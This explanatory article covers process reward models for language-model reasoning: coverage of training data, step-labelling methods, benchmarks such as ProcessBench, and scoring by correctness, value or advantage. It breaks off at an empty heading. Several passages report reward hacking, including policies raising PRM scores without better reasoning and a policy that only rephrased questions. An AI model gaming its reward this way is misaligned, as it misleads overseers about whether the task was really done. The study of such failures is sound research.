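# Process supervision of AI reasoning steps and its dependence on training-data coverage

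## What is process supervision, and what does it mean for its training data to cover a case?

Process supervision is a method of improving a language model's reasoning by giving feedback on each step. It applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. The main alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final answer. Developers use either kind of feedback to train a model or to choose among solutions it has already written. People cannot read every solution, so the feedback usually comes from a second model trained on a limited set of labelled examples. Its scores may not be accurate for reasoning unlike those examples.

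### Two kinds of feedback on one solution

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their labelling tool with a small algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose that a model writes this:

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
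3. So 5x = 6x − 7.
4. So x = 7.

The third line is wrong. The 2 outside the bracket has to multiply the 7 as well, so the line should read 5x = 6x − 14.

Outcome supervision compares 7 with 14 and marks the solution wrong, but the mistake could be in any of the four lines. Process supervision marks the first two lines right and the third wrong, which shows where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues think this more specific feedback explains much of the method's strength. A model trained on outcome labels has to infer where solutions go wrong, and on hard problems most attempts contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds little information.

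Suppose the fourth line had read "So x = 14". The mistakes in lines 3 and 4 would have cancelled out, so outcome supervision would have accepted the solution, but process supervision would still have marked line 3 as wrong.

The original fourth line is hard to label for a different reason. Its algebra is valid but rests on a false premise, so people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by labelling each solution only up to its first wrong step. This also kept their comparison of outcome and process supervision fair, because both kinds of label then show that a bad solution contains a mistake, and process labels add only its location.

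### The models involved

The policy is the model that writes the solutions. It writes each step from a prefix, which is the problem plus all the steps so far. When the model above writes line 3, the prefix is the problem and lines 1 and 2. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes the problem and a whole solution and returns one score, an estimate of whether the solution is right. A process reward model (PRM) returns a score after every step. For a problem q with steps s1 to sn, an ORM computes one value from (q, s1, …, sn), and a PRM computes a value from (q, s1, …, sj) for each j from 1 to n. The labels used to train a PRM come from people, from automatic trial completions of the solution, or from another language model.

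The scores have two main uses. In best-of-N, the policy generates N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates solutions that receive rewards, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded text more likely. Outcome supervision gives a single reward at the end of a solution, while a PRM can give one at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one common form, in which a step's reward is the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. A step rated 0.9 then receives a reward of about −0.1, and a step rated 0.05 receives about −3.

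### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a PRM's training data contain the prefixes and steps that it will later have to score. It comes in degrees. Almost no new solution repeats an old one word for word, so the practical question is whether the new case is similar enough for the learned judgement to carry over. (Theorists have exact measures, which compare how often two policies reach the same prefix and step.)

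The prefix belongs in the definition because the same step can be correct after one prefix and incorrect after another. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the letter p, which stands for a prime number in some problems and a probability in others. Two steps about p may look nearly identical but be unrelated. A dataset can therefore contain many steps that resemble a new one and still fail to cover it.

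A PRM is trained on two bodies of data, the text used to train its underlying language model and the labelled steps used to train it to score reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, started from finished mathematical language models, replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small component that outputs a score, and trained the result on labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues started from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences and continued its training on about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. They then trained it on PRM800K, their dataset of roughly 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. PRM800K is large for a human-annotated dataset but much smaller than the pretraining text. It is also narrow, because every problem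 came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and a single model wrote every solution.

Either body of data can lack a case. PRM800K contains no chemistry, but Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 60 questions from a recent Advanced Placement chemistry exam. Using it to pick the best of 100 solutions gave 80.0% correct answers, against 71.7% for taking the most common answer. The PRM's chemistry must have come from its earlier training, though the margin is only five questions, so the result is weak evidence. A gap in pretraining is harder to repair, because a few hundred thousand labels can teach a model what counts as a bad step but probably not a subject that its pretraining left out.

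Pretraining data can also contain problems from the test itself, so a good score may partly reflect memory. Lightman and colleagues tried to remove MATH problems from their mathematical pretraining text by string matching, but they could not guarantee that they had caught reworded copies.

### How a new case can fall outside the labels

Harder problems are the most obvious gap in coverage. PRM800K takes its problems from MATH. Math-Shepherd, a machine-labelled dataset used to train many public PRMs, takes its problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that neither dataset covers mathematical olympiad questions.

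A familiar problem can also be solved in an unfamiliar style. Zhu and colleagues gave several models the same puzzle, which lists the ten pairwise sums of five numbers and asks for the largest of the five. GPT-4o analysed and calculated. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters set up equations and solved them, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters tried out cases in a short chain of reasoning and got a badly wrong answer. A PRM trained only on labelled solutions from one model has to score the other models' solutions without any training examples of their styles.

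In other cases, the problem and the style are familiar but the mistake is new. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests this using fully correct solutions from PRM800K that GPT-4o rewrote to include particular flaws, such as circular reasoning, where a later step returns to an earlier one. For some of these flaws, the result depends on how a flaw is defined and also on coverage. *PRMBench* counts a redundant step as a flaw, whereas PRM800K's labellers marked a step "neutral" if it was correct but made no progress. If a PRM that learned to treat neutral steps as acceptable passes a redundant step, its judgement is consistent with its training labels.

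Moving to another field changes almost everything at once. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied PRMs trained on mathematical labels to college-level questions in 14 subjects, including law, where a step might apply a rule to the facts of a case and there is no calculation to check. What counts as a step can change too. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that a step in a derivation and a step in the trace of a running program are different kinds of object.

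Longer solutions that correct themselves fall outside the labels because of the convention of labelling only up to the first error. Suppose the algebra solution went on to a fifth line: "Wait, 2 times 7 is 14, so 5x = 6x − 14." The line is correct, but it comes after a mistake. If labelling always stops at the first mistake, the PRM's training data has no labels for steps that come after one. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The problem became more important once developers began to build models that routinely reconsider their own work.

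The last gap in coverage appears while the reward model is in use. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, while the reward model often stays fixed. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) describes how the policy's output usually drifts steadily away from the early output that the reward model learned from. An older experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) shows the possible effect, though its reward model judged video game play and not reasoning steps. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new Atari player from scratch. The score from the reward model kept rising, while the real game score collapsed. Harder problems and new fields fall outside the labels by accident, but this gap arises because training itself pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

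### How researchers test a PRM

One common test measures best-of-N accuracy. The policy writes N solutions to each test problem, the PRM picks one, and a program checks the final answer. The result can be compared with the accuracy of a majority vote among the N answers, which needs no PRM. The upper limit for any selection method is the share of problems where at least one of the N answers is right. Zhang and colleagues ran the test with N = 8 on seven mathematical benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2% and the upper limit was 74.7%, so a perfect selector could have gained only 8.5 points over majority voting.

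Best-of-N is a flawed test of a process reward model (PRM) because it checks only final answers. It doesn't penalize a PRM for giving a high score to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it may penalize one for correctly rejecting such a solution. The result also depends on the policy that generated the candidates.

A more direct test is whether the PRM can find the first wrong step. The standard version is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was still in use in 2026, for instance in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*. It contains 3,400 written solutions. For each one, the model under test must give the position of the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Wrong steps include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. Steps after the first error do not count, for the reason shown in line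 4 of the algebra example.

The problems come from four existing sets:

| Problem set | Level | Solutions with a wrong step | Solutions with no wrong step | Share of right answers with a wrong step on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 207 | 193 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 594 | 406 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 | 51.8% |

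Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each set. The counts in the table are uneven because annotators later found wrong steps in many of the solutions with right answers. On Omni-MATH, they found wrong steps in more than half of these solutions, which is a strong reason not to treat a right answer to a hard problem as proof of sound reasoning.

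Twelve models wrote the solutions, eight from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Meta's Llama family. The researchers left the four weaker models out of the two olympiad sets. One of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then re-divided all the solutions into steps of comparable size. People with doctoral-level mathematical training labelled the solutions, and the researchers gave them reference solutions for the olympiad problems, which they found difficult. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. If no three agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions over the whole process.

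The score is an F1, which usually combines precision and recall in machine learning but here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, F1 = 2ab/(a + b). The first, a, is the accuracy on solutions with a wrong step, where only the exact position of the first error counts as correct. The second, b, is the accuracy on solutions with no wrong step. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A PRM that passed every solution would have a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 would be zero, while an ordinary average would be 50%.

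Real PRMs can be much better at recognizing correct steps than wrong ones, or the reverse. On a different benchmark, which counts single steps, *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B properly classified 90.8% of correct steps but only 42.9% of wrong ones. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 66.9%, and the harmonic mean is 58.3%. Skywork-PRM-7B had the opposite imbalance, with 93.0% on wrong steps and 22.7% on correct ones.

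Some PRMs output a number rather than a verdict, so someone has to choose the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. For these models, Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that gave the best F1 score on GSM8K, the easiest of the four test sets, and applied it to all of them. This matters for coverage because a low F1 score on the olympiad problems may mean either that the PRM cannot tell good steps from bad ones there, or only that its numbers have shifted and the cut-off no longer fits.

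ProcessBench tests only some coverage gaps. It varies the difficulty of the problems and, within two model families, the style of the solutions. It includes no problems outside mathematics and no solutions from a policy trained against the PRM under test. Its solutions are also short, averaging between five and nine steps, and they get longer as the problems get harder, so a fall in accuracy from GSM8K to Omni-MATH combines the effects of difficulty and length. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias from the discarded solutions, which may have come from particularly hard problems. If so, the test is somewhat easier than the problem sets it draws on.

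## How are reasoning steps labelled as right or wrong?

A process reward model can learn to misjudge a step that is in its training data if the step is labelled wrongly. Coverage therefore depends on the labelling method as well as on the choice of problems. Researchers mainly label steps by paying people to judge them, by completing the solution several times from each step and counting how many attempts reach the right answer, or by having another language model judge them. Some recent methods use no step labels.

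### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K by having people label each step of solutions to MATH problems. The researchers had first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line, so the boundaries were clear. Labellers were shown the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, because that might have biased them towards one approach.

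The labellers gave each step one of three labels. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it was easy to verify. A positive step met the same conditions and also made progress towards the answer. Every other step was negative, so under these rules a labeller should reject even a correct step if it contains a calculation that is hard to verify.

Labelling had two phases. In the first, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. This was slow and repetitive, some solutions continued for many reasonable steps without getting closer to an answer, and the phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. In the second, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest PRM.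 The second phase had ten rounds, and Lightman and colleagues retrained the PRM between rounds.

Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer. Even so, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because a failed solution often has several good steps before its first bad one. With so few right answers, the dataset must contain few that were reached by bad reasoning, though *ProcessBench* found such solutions to be common on olympiad problems.

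For quality control, the researchers made test questions by taking some solutions and marking the steps that a labeller could reasonably reject. Before the second phase, each labeller answered 30 of these questions, and the researchers admitted only those who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, which is not a very strict requirement. They then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed labellers whose performance fell too far.

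The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The familiar figures of 800,000 labels and 75,000 solutions exclude quality-control labels and steps that labellers were unable to finish judging. If labellers gave up more often on difficult steps, which seems likely, the missing labels are concentrated on the steps where they would be most useful for training a PRM.

Human labelling also leaves steps after the first error unlabelled, and annotators cannot reliably judge mathematics they do not understand. Cost is the most immediate limit. It led Lightman and colleagues to label solutions from only one policy and other researchers to look for automatic methods.

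### Rollout labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human reader with a calculation. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they give a language model the problem and the solution up to and including that step. This completing model writes N separate endings, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If c of the N endings are right, the step can have either of two labels:

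- The soft label is the share of successes, c/N.
- The hard label is 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 if every ending fails.

The example below applies this to the algebra problem from the previous section, whose answer is 14, using eight completions. The counts are invented.

| Step | Is the step correct? | Completions with the right answer | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2: 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
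| Line 3: 5x = 6x − 7 | No | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| A sound opening step on an olympiad problem | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Line 2 gets a sensible label. Two completions made their own mistakes later, which lowers the soft label but leaves the hard label at 1.

Line 3 is wrong, but one completion corrected the missing factor of 2 and reached 14. That one success gives line 3 a hard label of 1, which trains the PRM to treat the line as correct. The soft label of 0.125 is closer to the correct value of 0.

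The olympiad step is mislabelled in the opposite way. It is correct, but the completing model cannot solve the problem from there, so both labels are 0.

Using more completions per step mislabels fewer correct steps but more wrong ones. If each completion from a correct step succeeds independently with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.4% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 and 92% when p is 0.01. But if the completing model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, N completions give that step a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 19% for 4 completions, 34% for 8 and 81% for 32.

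Wang and colleagues saw the second effect when they compared their method's labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing the completions, hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions per step and became less accurate as the number rose, because some wrong steps received positive labels. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, which a large model can usually solve, so the comparison gives little evidence about how the method labels correct steps on problems that are too hard for the model.

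In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the questions for the 160 steps from the completing model's training data, and its labels became markedly worse. They concluded that a completing model should ideally have learned the questions in advance. That is possible for a fixed training set with known answers, but the measured label quality may not hold for new problems.

Rollout labels don't distinguish good steps from bad ones on problems the completing model can almost never solve. Completions fail after both kinds of step, so every label is close to 0 and reflects only the problem's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues, who used eight completions per step, also deleted every step after the first one with a hard label of 0. Under that rule, a flawless solution to such a problem can be cut down to its first step, with that step labelled wrong.

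The Math-Shepherd dataset has about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote eight completions for each step. This takes a lot of computation, because a solution with 16 steps needs 128 completions.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with a method called OmegaPRM. It looks only for the first error and finds it by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where the error could be. Suppose the error is in step 11 of 16:

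1. Complete the solution eight times from the end of step 8. Some completions succeed, so the error comes later.
2. Complete it from the end of step 12. None succeed, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
3. Complete it from the end of step 10. Some succeed, so the error is in step 11 or 12.
4. Complete it from the end of step 11. None succeed, so step 11 is the first error.

This takes 32 completions. In general, with k completions per check and M steps, the number of completions grows with k log M, while checking every step takes kM. OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree and then searches those completions for errors too. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step. They trained on 1.5 million of these labels, chosen at random.

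The search depends on each check being right. If all eight completions from step 8 had failed by bad luck, the search would have moved to the first half of the solution and marked a correct step there as wrong. OmegaPRM's steps are pieces of roughly equal length, about 16 in an average solution, so a "step" may begin in the middle of a sentence.

Labels are unreliable on problems that are too hard or too easy for the completing model, so Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each of the 12,000 training questions 32 times and discarded any question it always or never got right. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes the hardest problems from the training data, leaving the PRM with no labelled examples from just beyond the completing model's ability.

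Their results were good, but most of the gain came from voting. Google's Gemini Pro solved 51% of 500 MATH problems when it answered once, and 69.4% with a vote among 64 answers weighted by PRM scores. An ordinary majority vote reached 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6% in the same test.

Researchers disagree about whether to train on hard or soft labels. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference in the resulting PRMs. On a small test set of their own, Luo and colleagues found soft labels better, with 70.1% of steps classified correctly against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on three million unfiltered samples, but hard labels did clearly better once they had filtered out unreliable samples. Each time they raised the number of successes required to count a step as correct, the PRM got worse.

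Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, while a soft label predicts what the completing model will do next. A correct step on a hard problem may get 0.25, and training on that label lowers the scores of correct steps. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate, since the soft label for a step with a true success rate of 50% has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Soft labels probably help most when the data contain many lucky recoveries like the one from line 3, and filtering removes many of those.

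Other variants save computing by making stronger assumptions. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, measured how unsure the model was about the words in each step and began their search where that uncertainty rose most sharply, since errors are more likely there. Their method marks every step of a right-answer solution as correct, without generating any completions. This is risky because *ProcessBench* found wrong steps in some right-answer solutions to MATH problems, which Han and colleagues also used. In a wrong-answer solution, their method labels every step after the located error as wrong, including any that corrects the error.

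All these methods need a known final answer to check against. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that OmegaPRM therefore cannot label steps in open-ended work.

### Judge labels and the consensus filter

A judge label comes from a language model that reads the solution and rates its steps directly. Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to verify each step. A judge needs no completions. It can also work without a known answer, so it can in principle label reasoning in fields that have no automatic way to check results.

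The weakness of this method is that its labels depend on how well the judge can follow the solution. Zhang and colleagues tested the same judge on *ProcessBench*. It passed 96.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions and 90.9% of the correct Omni-MATH ones. When a solution contained an error, it identified the first wrong step 62.8% of the time on GSM8K but only 36.6% on Omni-MATH. Its labels are therefore fairly reliable for correct solutions but poor for incorrect solutions to hard problems. This limit varies by judge. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, found 74.8% of the Omni-MATH errors.

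Judges and rollouts tend to fail in different ways, and Zhang and colleagues exploited this with a consensus filter. They labelled 860,000 samples by both methods and kept only those, about 40%, where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the first error. A PRM trained on these samples did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

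The filter catches both mistakes in the table above. For the olympiad problem, the rollouts place the error in the opening step, but the judge will probably accept that step, so the filter discards the sample. For the algebra solution, the rollouts give line 3 a hard label of 1 and place the error in line 4, where the solution states that x = 7 and after which completions rarely reach the correct answer. A competent judge would place the error in line 3, so the filter discards this sample too.

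Some bad labels can still pass the filter. In the version of the algebra solution where two mistakes cancel and line 4 reads "So x = 14", the answer is right and at least one completion succeeds from every line, so the rollouts show no error. If the judge also misses the error in line 3, the two methods agree and the filter keeps the solution as an example of correct reasoning.

In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues filtered three million samples down to 1.5 million. They used the same procedure to train the PRMs they released. The smaller PRM, with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 73.5 across the four parts of *ProcessBench*, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label its data. The PRM started from a model specialized in mathematics, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that agreement between two flawed methods can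 produce better labels than the judge's own.

The filter probably removes hard problems at a higher rate than easy ones, because completing models and judges both do worst on hard problems. The remaining data will have cleaner labels, but the problems will be easier on average.

Software can check some steps outright. In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, which takes its step labels from formal verification tools such as Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, and Isabelle, a program for checking proofs. These labels can be very accurate, but the tools can only check reasoning that someone can translate into their formal languages, and most written solutions are not in that form.

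### Training without step labels

Several methods avoid the cost of labelling steps by learning from final answers alone. One of them, called implicit process reward modelling, trains an outcome reward model in a mathematical form that lets its values for partial solutions serve as step rewards. All of these methods still need someone to know the right answers.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tried to remove that requirement too. Their method, uPRM, uses the probabilities an ordinary language model gives to possible next words. They take a solution and insert a plus sign after each step they suppose is correct and a minus sign after the step they suppose is the first error. They then look up the probability the model gives each sign.

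For the four-line algebra solution, there are five possibilities: the first error is in line 1, 2, 3 or 4, or there is no error. Suppose that the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after line 1, 0.9 after line 2, 0.3 after line 3 and 0.6 after line 4. The hypothesis that line 3 is the first error scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57. The hypothesis of no error scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.15. Line 3 is the best guess, and nobody has supplied a label or an answer. (The actual method adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

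Used this way, the model is simply a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this by scoring several solutions together. They join the solutions and their proposed labels into one long text, so the model reads the earlier ones as examples when it predicts the labels of later ones. A consistent set of labels makes each label easier to predict. However, the score can also be very high when every solution has the same label, whether or not the labels are correct, so the researchers had to add a correction.

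The PRM starts as a copy of the same language model with a small number of trainable parameters added. It proposes an error position for each solution, the original model scores the whole set of proposals, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. An extra term in the objective keeps the PRM from converging on one proposal too early. Once trained, the PRM processes solutions one at a time, like any other PRM. Training took about 5.5 hours, compared with 4.25 hours for a version trained on human labels with the same hardware and solutions.

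Gadetsky and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the language model and took solutions from PRM800K without the labels. The table gives F1 scores on *ProcessBench*. The table's judge is the same model, scoring each solution separately.

| Problem set | Judge | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gains are large, especially on the olympiad problems, but uPRM's scores still average a modest 48.4. Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5, although it started from a different model. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

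The uPRM researchers put more weight on how useful the scores are in practice. In a best-of-8 test on three mathematical benchmarks, uPRM averaged 60.1%, and the version trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. However, all ten PRMs tested scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test could barely separate good PRMs from mediocre ones. As a reward in reinforcement learning, uPRM made a small Qwen mathematics model about 4 points more accurate than rewarding correct final answers did. Reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without reasoning better, began later with uPRM than with the PRM trained on human labels, but it still occurred in some runs.

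uPRM is "unsupervised" in that it uses no labels, but its experiment drew on PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues had chosen most of that dataset's solutions by checking final answers and consulting a PRM trained on human labels. The experiment therefore used a collection that people had paid to assemble and that contained many convincing mistakes. A developer starting in a new field with unselected solutions may get weaker results.

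The method also depends heavily on the original language model, which has to read several solutions at once and assign meaningful probabilities to the signs. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest using a stronger model to do the scoring and a smaller one as the PRM. Either way, the training signal comes from what the scoring model already learned. If its pretraining left out a subject, its probabilities for that subject will be poor, and the method has no human labels or known answers to correct them.

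## What does a step's score mean, and how are the scores combined?

A PRM learns to predict its training labels, so the meaning of its scores depends on what those labels measure. A score of 0.75 may be the probability that a step is correct, or the probability that some model will reach the right answer from that step. This difference affects how developers should combine the scores and which changes in the data make them wrong.

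### The standard model and its loss

The scoring part of a standard PRM usually takes one of two forms. In place of the word predictor, Zhang and colleagues used two small layers that turn the model's internal state at the last token of a step into a score. Lightman and colleagues kept the ordinary word predictor and trained it to output a single token for positive, negative or neutral, so the probability of the token is the score. Both designs score every step in one pass over the solution. (Other PRMs write out a critique before giving a verdict.)

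The usual training objective is cross-entropy. Let y be a step's label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and let q be the PRM's score for that step. Over M labelled steps, the loss is

L = −(1/M) Σ [ y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q) ].

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given step. A correct step with a score of 0.9 adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. A wrong step with the same score adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For soft labels, Zhang and colleagues replaced this loss with the squared difference between the score and the label.

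Gadetsky and colleagues write the objective as the likelihood of the first error's position. This likelihood is the same kind of product that uPRM uses to compare possible positions, and its logarithm has the same terms as the cross-entropy loss if labelling stops at the first error.

If a PRM cannot tell a group of steps apart, its loss is lowest when it gives each one a score equal to the share of the group labeled 1. The score is therefore an estimate of how often similar steps in the training data were labeled 1. For steps unlike any in the training data, the loss does not constrain the score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss also treats every prefix as a separate classification problem. As a result, the score after line 4 may be inconsistent with the score after line 3.

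### Correctness, value and advantage

Researchers use "process reward" for three different quantities:

- Correctness is whether the step is right, given the prefix.
- Value, written Q, is the probability that a particular policy will reach the right answer if it continues from the end of the step.
- Advantage, written A, is the change in that probability, or the value after the step minus the value before it.

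*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the first usage to Lightman and colleagues and the second to Math-Shepherd, whose rollout labels estimate value. The paper uses the third.

The algebra problem from the earlier sections shows how the three can differ. The first two lines of its solution end with 5x = 2(3x − 7), and six of eight completions from there succeeded, which gives a value of 0.75. The table lists values for four possible third lines. The completions and the table's values are invented for illustration.

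| Third line | Correct? | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| So 5x = 6x − 14 | Yes | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| We need to find the numerator, x | Yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| Squaring both sides, 25x² = 4(3x − 7)² | Yes | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| So 5x = 6x − 7 | No | 0.125 | −0.625 |

A PRM that measures correctness should give the first three lines the same high score. The second line makes no progress, but only its advantage shows this. Its value is still 0.75 because value also reflects the work in earlier lines. The third line is valid algebra but a poor choice, because squaring introduces a false second solution, x = 14/11, that the policy has to reject.

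Lightman and colleagues' neutral label roughly describes a correct step with zero advantage. But they count neutral steps as positive when they score solutions, so their PRM measures correctness rather than progress.

Value and advantage also depend on the policy that finishes the solution. If a stronger policy could reach the correct answer from line 2 in 95% of attempts, the value of 0.75 would be wrong for that policy, even though the training data contained that prefix and step. A label for the step's correctness would still be right. A PRM trained on values can therefore become inaccurate when the reasoning is unfamiliar or when developers change the policy.

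Scoring steps for correctness has a different weakness when the scores guide a search. Zhang and colleagues tested a greedy search, in which the policy proposed eight next steps at a time and the PRM chose one. With their 72-billion-parameter PRM, the search averaged 66.6% across seven benchmarks. An ORM of the same size, choosing among eight finished solutions, averaged 66.5%. They suggest that values may suit search better, because a step can be correct and still not lead to the answer, as with the squared equation above.

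### Scoring progress with a second policy

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that step rewards should measure advantage. At the time, PRMs with automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome rewards, so their usefulness was in doubt.

The paper's argument starts from beam search, in which the policy writes several next steps for each of a few partial solutions, and the system keeps the best of the extended solutions and repeats. In the paper's example, one step follows a promising prefix and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another follows a weaker prefix and raises it by 0.20. If the system ranks by value alone (the chance of success after the step), it keeps the first and discards the second, because value mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it.

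Setlur and colleagues measure the advantage under a second policy, which they call the prover. The prover completes solutions from before and after each step, and the difference in its success rate is the advantage. Their full reward for a step is

Qᵖᵒˡⁱᶜʸ + α × Aᵖʳᵒᵛᵉʳ,

where α sets how much progress counts. If the prover were the policy itself, the second term would add nothing to reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithm already uses the policy's own advantages.

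The advantage is close to zero when the prover is too weak or too strong, because a weak prover fails both before and after most steps and a very strong one succeeds from either point. In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values as rewards, and the resulting policies only rephrased the question. A restated question keeps a high value when the prover can solve the problem anyway.

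One way to build a prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time from one step and 30% from another, the gap is 20 points. With K = 4, the prover's success rates are 34% and 76%, a gap of 42 points. With K = 32, they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter policy, K = 4 did best, while 2 and 32 did worse.

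They trained PRMs to predict these advantages and called them process advantage verifiers. The experiments used Google's Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on MATH problems. Beam search with the new scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM, but that comparison changes both the score and the search method. In a fairer comparison, with beam search used for both, the combined score was about eight times as compute-efficient as value alone.

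In reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, the combined reward gave test accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone and matched their accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter policy. A prover can therefore help a policy stronger than itself, provided it succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones.

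Setlur and colleagues also measured a trade-off between coverage and label noise. A fixed budget of completions can go towards new solutions, which add prefixes, or towards more completions from each existing prefix, which make its label more accurate. Adding prefixes gave better search results when the budget was small, but reducing label noise helped more when it was larger.

Later work has been more cautious about adding step rewards everywhere. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the concern that a PRM can be biased or exploitable, while a reliable check of the final answer is much harder to exploit. Its method applies to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several solutions to the same problem. When every solution is wrong, they all receive the same reward from the answer check and the algorithm learns nothing. *VeriGate* therefore uses the PRM only when the answer check provides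 no learning signal.

Gan and colleagues adopted a similar rule and compared several PRMs. The policy averaged 59.2% on six mathematical benchmarks before training and 63.0% after GRPO with answer checking alone. It averaged 59.0% when they added a standard PRM trained on part of PRM800K, and 63.3% when they added Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM. These results show that step rewards can cancel the benefit of training, even when developers use them only on problems where every attempt failed. They do not contradict Setlur and colleagues, because these PRMs judge correctness and the comparison did not include an advantage verifier.

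### Step rewards from outcome labels

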